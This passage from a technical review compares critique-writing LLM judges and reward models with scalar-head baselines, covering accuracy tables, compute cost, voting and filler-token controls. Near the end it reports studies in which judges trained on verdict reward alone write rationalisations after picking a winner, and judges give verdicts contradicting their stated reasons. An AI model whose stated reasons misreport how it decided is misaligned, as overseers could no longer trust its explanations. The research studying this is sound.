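Their scoring rule may suit written reasoning unusually well because a judge can write out its two checks in order, first of the content and then of the voice. A judge choosing between two decent essays has no such procedure to follow.

### Against scalar-head models trained on the same data

Other studies use a scalar-head model as the baseline instead of a verdict-only judge.

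In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of judge from two small models. They used two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2-Preference, and added the same 707 difficult examples to each. For their own judge, they had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning traces for those 707 examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy in percent.

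| Judge | Llama-3 8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning, supervised | 72.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| CLoud, retrained | 80.4 | 80.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Scalar head reading DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 80.7 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
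| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Think-J scores highest in all four columns, but its lead ranges from 0.2 to 8.0 points over the plain scalar-head model and from 1.8 to 29.5 points over the verdict-only judge. The 29.5-point lead reflects a failed training run, in which the verdict-only Llama judge's score fell from 68.8% to 54.6%.

The scalar-head baseline's accuracy also varies widely with the base model. Trained on the same HelpSteer2 data, it got 91.8% of RewardBench's reasoning items right when it started from Llama and 61.4% when it started from Qwen. More than half of Think-J's 8-point lead comes from the reasoning category. Because RewardBench's mathematics items contain formatting cues, both of the baseline's scores may reflect formatting more than mathematics.

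Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning and report the better one in each column. With HelpSteer2 and Llama, the weaker one reached 83.2%, slightly below the scalar-head model. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than the choice between these two kinds. GRPO reached 84.1%, while PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards, reached only 73.2%.

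They also split HH-RLHF into four groups by estimated label quality and trained both models on each group. On the two better groups, the scalar-head model was at least as accurate as Think-J. On the two worse groups, its accuracy dropped sharply, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. Reasoning may therefore help partly by keeping the judge from learning bad labels, in which case cleaner data would narrow the gap.

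In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report larger and more consistent gains. They started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on the same 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained one judge on the long private reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and another on the short explanations QwQ-32B gave afterward.

| Model | HelpSteer2, held-out | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
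|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short critique, supervised | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Long reasoning, supervised | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Long reasoning, then GRPO | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

The judge that wrote short critiques was no better than the scalar-head model. Long reasoning raised that judge's accuracy by 7 to 8 points on the two unfamiliar benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, the long traces averaged about 2,300 tokens and the short critiques about 450. The lesson therefore applies to long reasoning, not to all text written before a verdict.

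The 8-point lead over the scalar head on RewardBench depends on a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues' scalar-head model, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, scored 83.9% on the same benchmark, though it started from an earlier Llama release and trained on roughly 10,000 pairs instead of 6,000. Hong and colleagues' judge would lead that model by 2.5 points.

Feng, He and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University found in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) that the standard recipe can fail completely. They trained judges from four small models on three datasets of 14,000 to 20,000 pairs. The training used no traces from a teacher, and the judges wrote one critique per judgment. Their GRPO judges follow the designs of RM-R1 and of J1, a judge from Whitehouse and colleagues. J1's pairwise form names the better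 answer, while its pointwise form writes a score for each answer and earns a reward when the preferred answer scores higher. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two larger base models.

| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B: helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics | Llama-3.1 8B: helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
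| Verdict only, pairwise | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning with GRPO, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning with GRPO, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning with Feng and colleagues' loss | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

Both GRPO judges were less accurate than the scalar-head model in all twelve combinations of base model and dataset. In mathematics, where reasoning should help most, they did little better than guessing.

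Feng and colleagues' own judge won all twelve. It critiques one answer at a time and uses the probability of Yes as its score. Let p⁺ be that probability for the preferred answer, averaged over several critiques, and p⁻ the same for the rejected one. The loss has the form of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{p^{+}}{p^{+}+p^{-}}$$

Its gradient contains two weights. The first is p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻), the judge's current probability of ranking the pair wrongly, so training concentrates on pairs the judge gets wrong. The second gives each critique a share of the credit in proportion to its Yes probability. Suppose four critiques of the preferred answer lead to Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their shares are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Training subtracts the equal share of 0.25 from each, so it promotes the first two critiques and discourages the last two. If p⁺ is 0.5 and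 p⁻ is 0.3, the first weight is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and it scales the whole update. The signs are reversed for the rejected answer.

This makes it the best test in the group of whether critiques help a judge that reads one answer at a time. The scalar-head baseline used the same type of loss and the same labels, and neither model had a teacher. The critique judge led by 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.4 to 2.7 on instruction following and 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. The Qwen 7B judge's mathematics result is uncertain because the paper gives two accuracies for it, 87.6% and 85.4%, and the lower one would cut its lead to 0.9 points.

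An ablation with Llama-3.2-3B shows that critiques helped little unless the model was trained to write them. A scalar-head model that read critiques from the untrained Llama model scored at most 0.9 points higher than one that read none, while Feng and colleagues' judge scored 1.3 to 4.4 points higher. The loss mattered much more than the critiques. When Feng and colleagues removed its first weight, the judge lost 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and 19.5 in mathematics.

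Chen and colleagues quote scores for DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes critiques, and DeepSeek-PairRM, a judge of the same size that doesn't. DeepSeek-GRM scores lower on RewardBench (86.0% against 87.1%) but higher on RMB (69.0% against 58.2%). Chen and colleagues don't say whether the two models had the same training data, so these results can't count as a matched comparison.

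### How closely the comparisons match

The table sets out what each comparison holds constant. The last column gives the reasoning judge's lead in percentage points.

| Reasoning judge and baseline | Same base | Same data | Same training method | Same inference budget | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, answers only, full data | Yes | Labels yes, traces no | No | No | 3.8 |
| RM-R1 traces, answers only, 9,000 pairs | Yes | Labels yes, traces no | Yes, supervised | No | 2.6 |
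| UnifiedReward with reasoning, GRPO on answers | Yes | Traces no, exact pairs not stated | Only the last stage | No | 4.8 |
| WavReward, no reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the format reward | No | 1.1 to 21.7 |
| Think-J, scalar head | Yes | Labels yes, traces no | No | No | 0.2 to 8.0 |
| Think-RM, scalar head | Yes | Labels yes, traces no | No | No | 1.4 to 8.3 |
| Feng's judge, scalar head | Yes | Yes | Similar loss, plus sampled critiques | No | 1.3 to 9.1 |
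| Pairwise GRPO judge, scalar head | Yes | Yes | No | No | −30.8 to −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-PairRM | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | −1.1 and 10.8 |

The fifth column is the same in every row because a judge that reasons writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, while its baseline writes one or none. Only *WavReward* compares judges with the same base model, data and reinforcement learning, and it concerns speech. The nearest equivalent for text would be to train RM-R1's answers-only judge with GRPO.

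### What the teacher's traces contribute

Reinforcement learning makes a teacher nearly unnecessary for a large model. Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench before training. Reinforcement learning without the teachers' reasoning traces raised this to 89.5% with a plain prompt, and to 90.8% with a prompt telling the model to classify each request as chat or reasoning, write a weighted list of criteria for chat requests, and solve reasoning problems itself. Starting from the teachers' traces raised the score to 91.4%, only 0.6 points more.

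The traces mattered more to smaller models. The score of Huang and colleagues' Llama judge rose from 68.8% to 80.8% with reinforcement learning alone, and to 84.1% when the judge was first trained on the 707 traces. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models rarely produce good criteria on their own, so the reward has little to reinforce.

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the out-of-distribution gain came from imitating the teacher model, QwQ-32B. The scalar-head baseline was not trained on the teacher's text. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added 6.7 points on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, but only 0.9 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. It mostly fitted the judge to the preferences in its training data, and made its reasoning shorter.

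Two results are evidence against another possible explanation, that Feng and colleagues' GRPO judges failed because they had not learned from traces. Huang and colleagues' judge, which was a similar size, learned well without traces. The published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge had learned from traces, but when Feng and colleagues tested it on their mathematics pairs, it scored only 55.0%, and 55.9% after further training on those pairs.

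Formatting is another possible cause. Feng and colleagues' GRPO reward was zero for both wrong and unreadable verdicts, so the reward did not distinguish between the two errors. Huang and colleagues subtract half a point for a badly formatted verdict. When they removed that penalty, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 85.3% to 81.6% for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 90.5% to 79.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

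## How much of the gain comes from extra compute?

Extra compute explains part of the gain, and nearly all of it in one prominent result. After training on UltraFeedback, Mahan and colleagues' critique-writing judge beat their verdict-only judge on RewardBench almost entirely because it took 32 votes per item. In other experiments, a single critique gave a clear lead, and methods that used more compute without reasoning about the answers gained much less. But none of these experiments shows whether the words of a critique matter or only the extra passes through the network.

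A developer can give a judge more compute by having it write more tokens before the verdict, by sampling more critiques and combining them, or by using a larger model. These methods add very different amounts of compute.

### What a critique costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes. Reading a token takes about the same number. If a judge reads n tokens and writes K critiques of m tokens each, its cost relative to a single pass over the input is therefore

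$$\frac{n+Km}{n}=1+\frac{Km}{n}$$

This estimate assumes that the judge processes the input once and reuses the cached result for every critique. It also leaves out the compute used to attend to earlier tokens, which is small for short texts.

A judge that writes a 400-token critique of a 500-token input processes 900 tokens, 1.8 times as many as a single pass over the input. With 32 critiques, it processes 13,300 tokens, or about 27 times as many. Without the cache, it would process the input 32 times, and the ratio would be about 58. If it instead wrote one piece of reasoning as long as that of Hong and colleagues' judge, about 2,300 tokens, the ratio would be 5.6.

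Because compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, we can also use these ratios to find the larger model that would make a fair comparison. An 8-billion-parameter judge that writes one 400-token critique uses about as many operations as a 14-billion-parameter model that writes nothing. With 32 critiques, it uses as many as a model of about 213 billion parameters that writes nothing. Comparing the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model that writes nothing therefore holds size constant but not compute.

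The difference is much larger when measured in time. A model can read all the tokens of its input at once, but it has to write a critique one token at a time, fetching its weights from memory again for each token. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge that can either give its verdict as its first token or reason first. The immediate verdict took 0.12 seconds and the reasoned one 27 seconds, about 230 times as long. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a critique takes more than 100 times the computation of a scalar-head model, which is closer to this ratio of times than to the ratio of operation counts.

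### What voting adds

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict in 70% of its critiques of a given pair. A majority vote of three critiques is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of 31 is right about 99% of the time. But if only 30% of the critiques are right, a majority of 31 is almost always wrong. Voting reduces the randomness of sampling, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. Part of the gain from voting therefore comes from reducing noise that a verdict-only judge doesn't have.

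Mahan and colleagues report scores with and without voting for all three rounds of DPO training. The table shows overall RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Round | After UltraFeedback, one explanation | After UltraFeedback, 32 votes | After UltraInteract, one explanation | After UltraInteract, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 |

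The verdict-only judge scored 78.9% after training on UltraFeedback. With one explanation, the reasoning judge scored slightly lower in the first two rounds and 0.3 points higher in the third. The paper's main text reports a 3.8-point gain from voting, which would imply a score of 78.1% without voting, while the table shows a gain of 3.0 to 3.5 points. By either figure, the reasoning judge with one explanation was about as accurate as the verdict-only judge on this test.

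After training on UltraInteract, however, the reasoning judge led the verdict-only judge by 16.4 points on RewardBench's reasoning items. According to the main text, voting added 4.9 of those points, so the lead without voting was still more than 11 points.

This subtraction is rough, because the 4.9 points are an average over all of RewardBench, while the lead is on reasoning items alone. Most of that lead would probably remain if the model wrote only one explanation, since voting added only 3.7 to 4.7 points on held-out UltraInteract pairs, which also test reasoning. If the four categories count equally and the entire gain from voting came from reasoning items, voting would add almost 20 points there, enough to account for the whole lead, but this is unlikely.

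On the same held-out pairs, the reasoning judge trailed the models that wrote no explanations by about four points when it voted over 32 explanations. With only one explanation, its best score fell to 85.6%, and the gap grew to more than eight points.

Zhang and colleagues' judge depended less on its 32 votes. On GSM8K, they compared voting with greedy decoding, in which the judge writes a single critique and always picks the most probable next token. Two votes were enough to beat greedy decoding at all three model sizes, and accuracy kept rising with more votes. For the example above, two critiques would take 2.6 times as much compute as a single pass, far less than 27 times. On college mathematics, a single critique beat the discriminative model.

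Voting can also help by making scores finer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. Two good answers may both get an 8 from one critique, but their totals over eight critiques might be 63 and 61. A scalar head or the probability of a verdict token can separate close answers without voting, so this part of the gain comes from working around a limitation of whole-number scores and isn't evidence that written reasoning raises accuracy.

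The 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks with one critique, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Liu and colleagues' scalar-head model of the same size averaged 68.6%. The judge therefore had slightly more than half of its final 2.4-point lead with one critique, and the other 31 added the rest.

Liu and colleagues also compare voting with a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge with 32 votes scored 88.5%, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.4%. They conclude that drawing more samples can be a better use of resources than increasing model size. The smaller judge does need less memory, but its 32 critiques take many times more operations than one critique from the larger model, because DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models use only about 37 billion parameters for each token.

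A fair comparison for a judge with 32 votes would be an ensemble that averages the scores of several separately trained scalar-head models on the same answer. At the lengths in the example, about 27 such models would use the same compute as the judge. Neither Mahan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include such an ensemble, so their comparisons can't show whether averaging over critiques is better than averaging over models.

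### Reasoning compared with other uses of compute

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and computing operations as three small Qwen3 models judged RewardBench pairs with thinking mode on or off. They prompted the models without training them as judges, so the results concern reasoning at the time of judging and avoid the training confounds discussed in earlier sections.

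The non-thinking models also received other kinds of help: a written rubric, a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5, seven worked examples, or a combination of several judgments using three times the compute. The table shows the unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories in percent. The last column shows the compute used by the 4-billion-parameter model relative to its non-thinking baseline.

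| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Relative compute, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 51.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several judgments combined | 53.8 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Rubric | 52.9 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Seven examples | 56.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Thinking | 62.0 | 77.9 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every model size. It used 1.8 times the compute in the two larger models and 2.2 times in the smallest. The seven examples used more than eight times the compute and added about four points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rubric added almost five points and the reference answer six, and both used less compute than thinking. The reference answer also brings in knowledge from a stronger model, and the compute figure presumably leaves out the work of writing it.

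These comparisons show that using more compute doesn't automatically make a judge more accurate. They are weaker evidence that the gain comes from the content of the reasoning, because the other methods' extra compute adds little new analysis of the pair being judged. The seven examples come before the pair in the prompt, and a language model reads from left to right, so its computation on the examples can't depend on the answers that follow. Combining several judgments mostly repeats the same calculation and averages out the randomness in picking a verdict.

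A larger model, by contrast, uses its extra operations to process the pair itself. Jayarao and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking uses about as much compute as a 3-billion-parameter model without it, and it scored 77.9%. The 4-billion-parameter model without thinking uses about 30% more and scored 79.1%. Among the smaller models, the 0.6-billion-parameter model with thinking scored 62.0%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model without thinking scored 67.6%, again with about 30% more compute.

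For these small prompted models, increasing model size was about as good a use of compute as adding reasoning, though the two improved accuracy on different kinds of items. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter model without it on RewardBench's reasoning items (86.9% to 77.1%) but lower on the safety items (71.7% to 84.2%).

The results are more favorable to reasoning when the judges are trained. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer A or B immediately. They then used GRPO to train the same models to reason when the word "tie" follows the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

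| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, first token | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| 4B, after reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 8B, first token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| 8B, after reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

Doubling the model's size added only 0.7 points when it gave an immediate verdict. Reasoning added 4.6 points to the smaller model and 6.6 to the larger one. A 4-billion-parameter judge that writes as many tokens as it reads uses the same number of operations as an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes nothing, but the smaller judge takes far longer to run.

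Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in learned knowledge can't explain the gap between them. Reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of the immediate verdicts (by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark), but it trained only the reasoning mode, which may have given that mode an advantage. By contrast, the UnifiedReward judge of images and video in the previous section lost only 0.7 points when it answered without reasoning. How much a judge relies on written reasoning at test time evidently varies with the model and the task.

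*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a 14-billion-parameter judge. On the same three benchmarks, the judge averaged 76.8% when it gave its verdict in a single token and 82.9% after it reconsidered that verdict in writing. The best scalar-head model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 79.7%. A pass through that model takes five times as many operations as a pass through the smaller one, so the smaller judge could write up to four times the length of its input before it used more operations than the larger model.

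The two models had different training data. Wu and colleagues also report results for a stronger scalar-head model, Skywork-Reward-V2, built on the same Qwen3-8B model as their judge. It averaged 83.2% in a single pass, only one point below their judge after reasoning, and scored higher than the judge on RewardBench and JudgeBench but lower on RM-Bench. Its developers trained it on about 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples. On these benchmarks, a large amount of training data can apparently replace most of the accuracy that reasoning adds, so a developer can train on more data once instead of using extra compute for every judgment.

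Both teams also reduced compute by letting the judge skip its reasoning when it was confident. Zhu and colleagues measure confidence by the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B. Their selective judge averaged 81.1%, which kept 4.3 of the 6.1 points that full reasoning added. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge gave an immediate verdict on 39% of the test items. It averaged 84.3%, slightly better than with reasoning on every item, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. Reasoning on those 39% of items therefore did not improve accuracy overall.

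### Solving and judging on a fixed budget

When a judge picks the best of several solutions, the developer could also spend its compute on more solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared generative judging with self-consistency, which uses no judge and returns the most common final answer. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the cost of S solutions with V critiques each is

$$C=S\,(1+\lambda V)$$

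in units of one solution, provided that the same size of model writes both. Their fine-tuned judge wrote critiques up to twice as long as the solutions. Eight solutions with 32 critiques each would therefore cost as much as 520 solutions with no critiques.

On competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, the judge needed only a quarter as many solutions to match self-consistency, but eight times as much total compute. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Critiques still helped beyond that point, but beating self-consistency's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, matching self-consistency took four times as much compute, and a 2.5% improvement took 16 times as much.

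The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' result on MATH, where their judge needed only about five solutions to match the discriminative model's accuracy with 32. At 32 votes per solution, those five solutions require about 160 critiques. The judge saves 27 solutions, so it saves compute only if a critique takes less than about a sixth as much compute as a solution. That may be true in their experiment, where a large Gemini model wrote the solutions and a much smaller Gemma model wrote the critiques. The judge would not save compute if the same model wrote both at similar lengths.

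Training mattered more than the number of critiques. In Singhi and colleagues' experiments, a judge fine-tuned for the task needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Gemma judges beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, when both used 32 votes.

Singhi and colleagues don't test a scalar-head model. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compare a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar-head model with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks. Both models check solutions that a separate 32-billion-parameter model wrote for problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

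Checking 32 solutions took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations with the scalar-head model and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ with Heimdall, about 76 times as many. Most of the increase comes from Heimdall's size, since it has about 21 times as many parameters. Written reasoning accounts for the remaining factor of between three and four.

Even with little compute, the scalar-head model did worse on its own than self-consistency. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 32 solved 60.8% of the problems, while self-consistency solved 66.6%. Montgomery and colleagues then combined the two methods in two ways. One version adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total, which solved 68.8%. The other averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions reach it, which solved 69.1%. Scoring the solutions added only 2% to the compute used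 to write them.

Heimdall also penalized weakly supported answers. With the same total compute for solving and checking, the scalar-head combination led Heimdall by 6.1% at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5% at 10¹⁶. Heimdall did better above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions, where additional solutions helped little.

This experiment is more useful for deciding how to spend a fixed compute budget than for measuring whether written critiques raise accuracy. The two judges differ in size and training data as well as in whether they write critiques, and the advantage at small budgets comes mainly from having compute left for more solutions. A better test of what writing contributes would compare a critique-writing judge with a scalar-head model made just large enough to use the same amount of compute.

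### Replacing the reasoning with dots

Even that test would not show whether the gain comes from the extra compute or from the content of the reasoning. A judge that writes 400 tokens before its verdict gets 400 additional forward passes and can also use the words it wrote. To separate the two effects, researchers who study reasoning in language models replace the written reasoning with the same number of filler tokens, such as dots, and measure how much accuracy remains.

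Filler tokens give the network more computation, because it produces new hidden states at each dot and can use all of them when it reaches the verdict. But the dots can't record an intermediate result for later passes to build on, because each next token is fixed in advance, whatever the network has just computed. Filler therefore adds calculations that can run in parallel, while written reasoning also lets the model carry out a long chain of steps in order.

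*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of the test, in which filler ranged from no tokens to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reviews such work, notes that accuracy fell when filler replaced reasoning sentences, and infers that models need training before they can use filler.

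In *Think before you speak*, Goyal and Ji (2023) trained models with a learnable "pause" token added to the input, and read the answer only after the last pause. A 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight tasks when both its pretraining and its fine-tuning included pauses. The gain was 18% on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, but only 1% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. If judges behave similarly, extra computation might help them notice something in an answer more than it helps them check a calculation.

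Pfau and Merrill (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that filler can sometimes replace reasoning completely. Their models used dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when answering immediately, but they learned to do this only with specific, detailed supervision. Later findings are mixed. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites reports that long meaningless sequences can improve performance on certain tasks, but says that a systematic explanation is still lacking.

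No published study appears to have applied this control to a judge or reward model. The closest evidence comes from judges that wrote real critiques and gained little or nothing on RewardBench, such as Hong and colleagues' short-critique judge and the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained to imitate its own explanations. These results show that extra passes alone don't guarantee a gain, though a gain may still require them.

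A proper control needs three judges trained from the same base model and labels: one that answers immediately, one that answers after 400 dots, and one that answers after a 400-token critique. If the dots closed most of the accuracy gap between the other two, extra computation would be the main cause of the gain. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the judge might not have learned to use them. A fourth judge could write unreadable tokens that can carry information from one step to the next, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026). If it matched the critique-writing judge, the gain would depend on working in steps and not on putting the assessment into language.

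## Does the verdict depend on what the critique says?

The verdict depends partly on what the critique says, but a judge can also give the right verdict with a poor critique. If written reasoning raises accuracy, verdicts should become more accurate when critiques improve and less accurate when they are damaged. Scalar-head models are usually more accurate when a stronger model writes the critiques they read, and rewarding a judge for good reasons usually makes its verdicts more accurate. But accuracy can rise while the reasons get worse. The most direct test would be to edit a trained judge's own critique just before it gives its verdict, and no published study appears to have done that.

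### Critiques from six writers

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* varied who wrote the critiques but kept the preference labels the same. The researchers trained scalar-head models on 5,000 pairs of chat answers, starting from three different language models. From each, they trained one version without critiques and six that read a critique after each answer. Each of the six used a different critique writer, the same one for training and testing. The table gives the unweighted average of the four RewardBench categories, in percent.

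| Writer of the critiques | Started from LLaMA2-7B base | Started from Command-35B base | Started from Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

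All six critique-writing models were prompted to write one short paragraph, so the reward models did about the same amount of extra computation whichever critique they read. The differences between writers must therefore come mostly from what the critiques contained. With the two base models, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by 8.3 and 11.5 points, while critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the weakest writer, lowered it by 2.7 points with one and raised it by 0.8 with the other.

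With the LLaMA2-7B base model, the weakest writer's critiques lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points in three categories but raised it by 37 points in Chat, where the version without critiques was right only 20% of the time.

Command R had already trained on a large amount of preference data, and critiques from every writer except GPT-4 Turbo made it 3.7 to 8.4 points worse. The small gain from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques came entirely from the Chat Hard category. The researchers suggest that a model that already judges well has less to learn from critiques. That would explain a small gain but not a loss of 8 points, which suggests that the model relied on misleading critiques or that the added text interfered with what it already did well.

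A stronger writer also has more knowledge, so its critiques could hint to the reward model which answer is better. To test this, the researchers asked Command R+ to score each answer directly from 0 to 10. It gave the better answer a higher score in only 6.7% of the reasoning items, far below the accuracy of the reward models that read its critiques. They conclude that the critiques do more than pass on knowledge. But two answers with the same whole-number score apparently count as an error, so the low figure probably reflects ties more than a lack of knowledge.

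More training data could replace the critiques. In a separate experiment, the benefit of Command R+'s critiques shrank as the number of training pairs grew and had almost disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

The researchers trained a new model for each writer, so the critiques could also have changed what the network learned. *MM-RLHF* avoided this problem by swapping in human critiques only at test time, and accuracy still rose.

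### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge's verdict may depend less on its own critique. In pairwise judging there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge can easily reach the right one with a bad argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares pairwise judging with solving mathematics problems. Models almost never reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but they often chose the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. Wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong critiques.

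Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how often a judge gives the same reasons as people. They call this rationale consistency. They took human explanations from the HelpSteer3 dataset and had GPT-5 split each one into separate, specific points. The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another language model then pairs the judge's reasons with the human ones, using each reason at most once, and gives every match a score from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge found:

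$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here H_k is the set of human reasons for pair k, and S_k is the highest total match score that any pairing gives.

In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the answer that people preferred. The critique from o3-mini praises that answer's emoji and its heading, which promises advertisements under 100 characters, but matches none of the four reasons people gave. The critique from o3 checks the lengths and points out that the other answer never names the product. It matches three of the four reasons, for a score of 0.75.

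Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together. But o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their overall accuracy was about the same. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. A critique with a low score may still be right, because the judge may have a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention. A judge could also score high by picking a winner first and then finding good reasons for it, so a high score doesn't prove that the reasons produced the verdict.

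Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained judges with GRPO using two different rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the verdict reward by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, so the judge needed both. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The two judges earned nearly the same verdict reward during training.

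For the judge trained on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge often chose the winner first and then praised it.

A third training run rewarded only the reasons, and the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them. A verdict evidently doesn't follow from the text before it unless training keeps the two connected.

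*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation. It measures spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the main point of a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, using human reviews where they were available. The table gives results in percent for judges based on Qwen3-14B. The RewardBench 2 items here are pairs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

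| Training | HelpSteer3: accuracy | Spurious | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Spurious | PPE: accuracy | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
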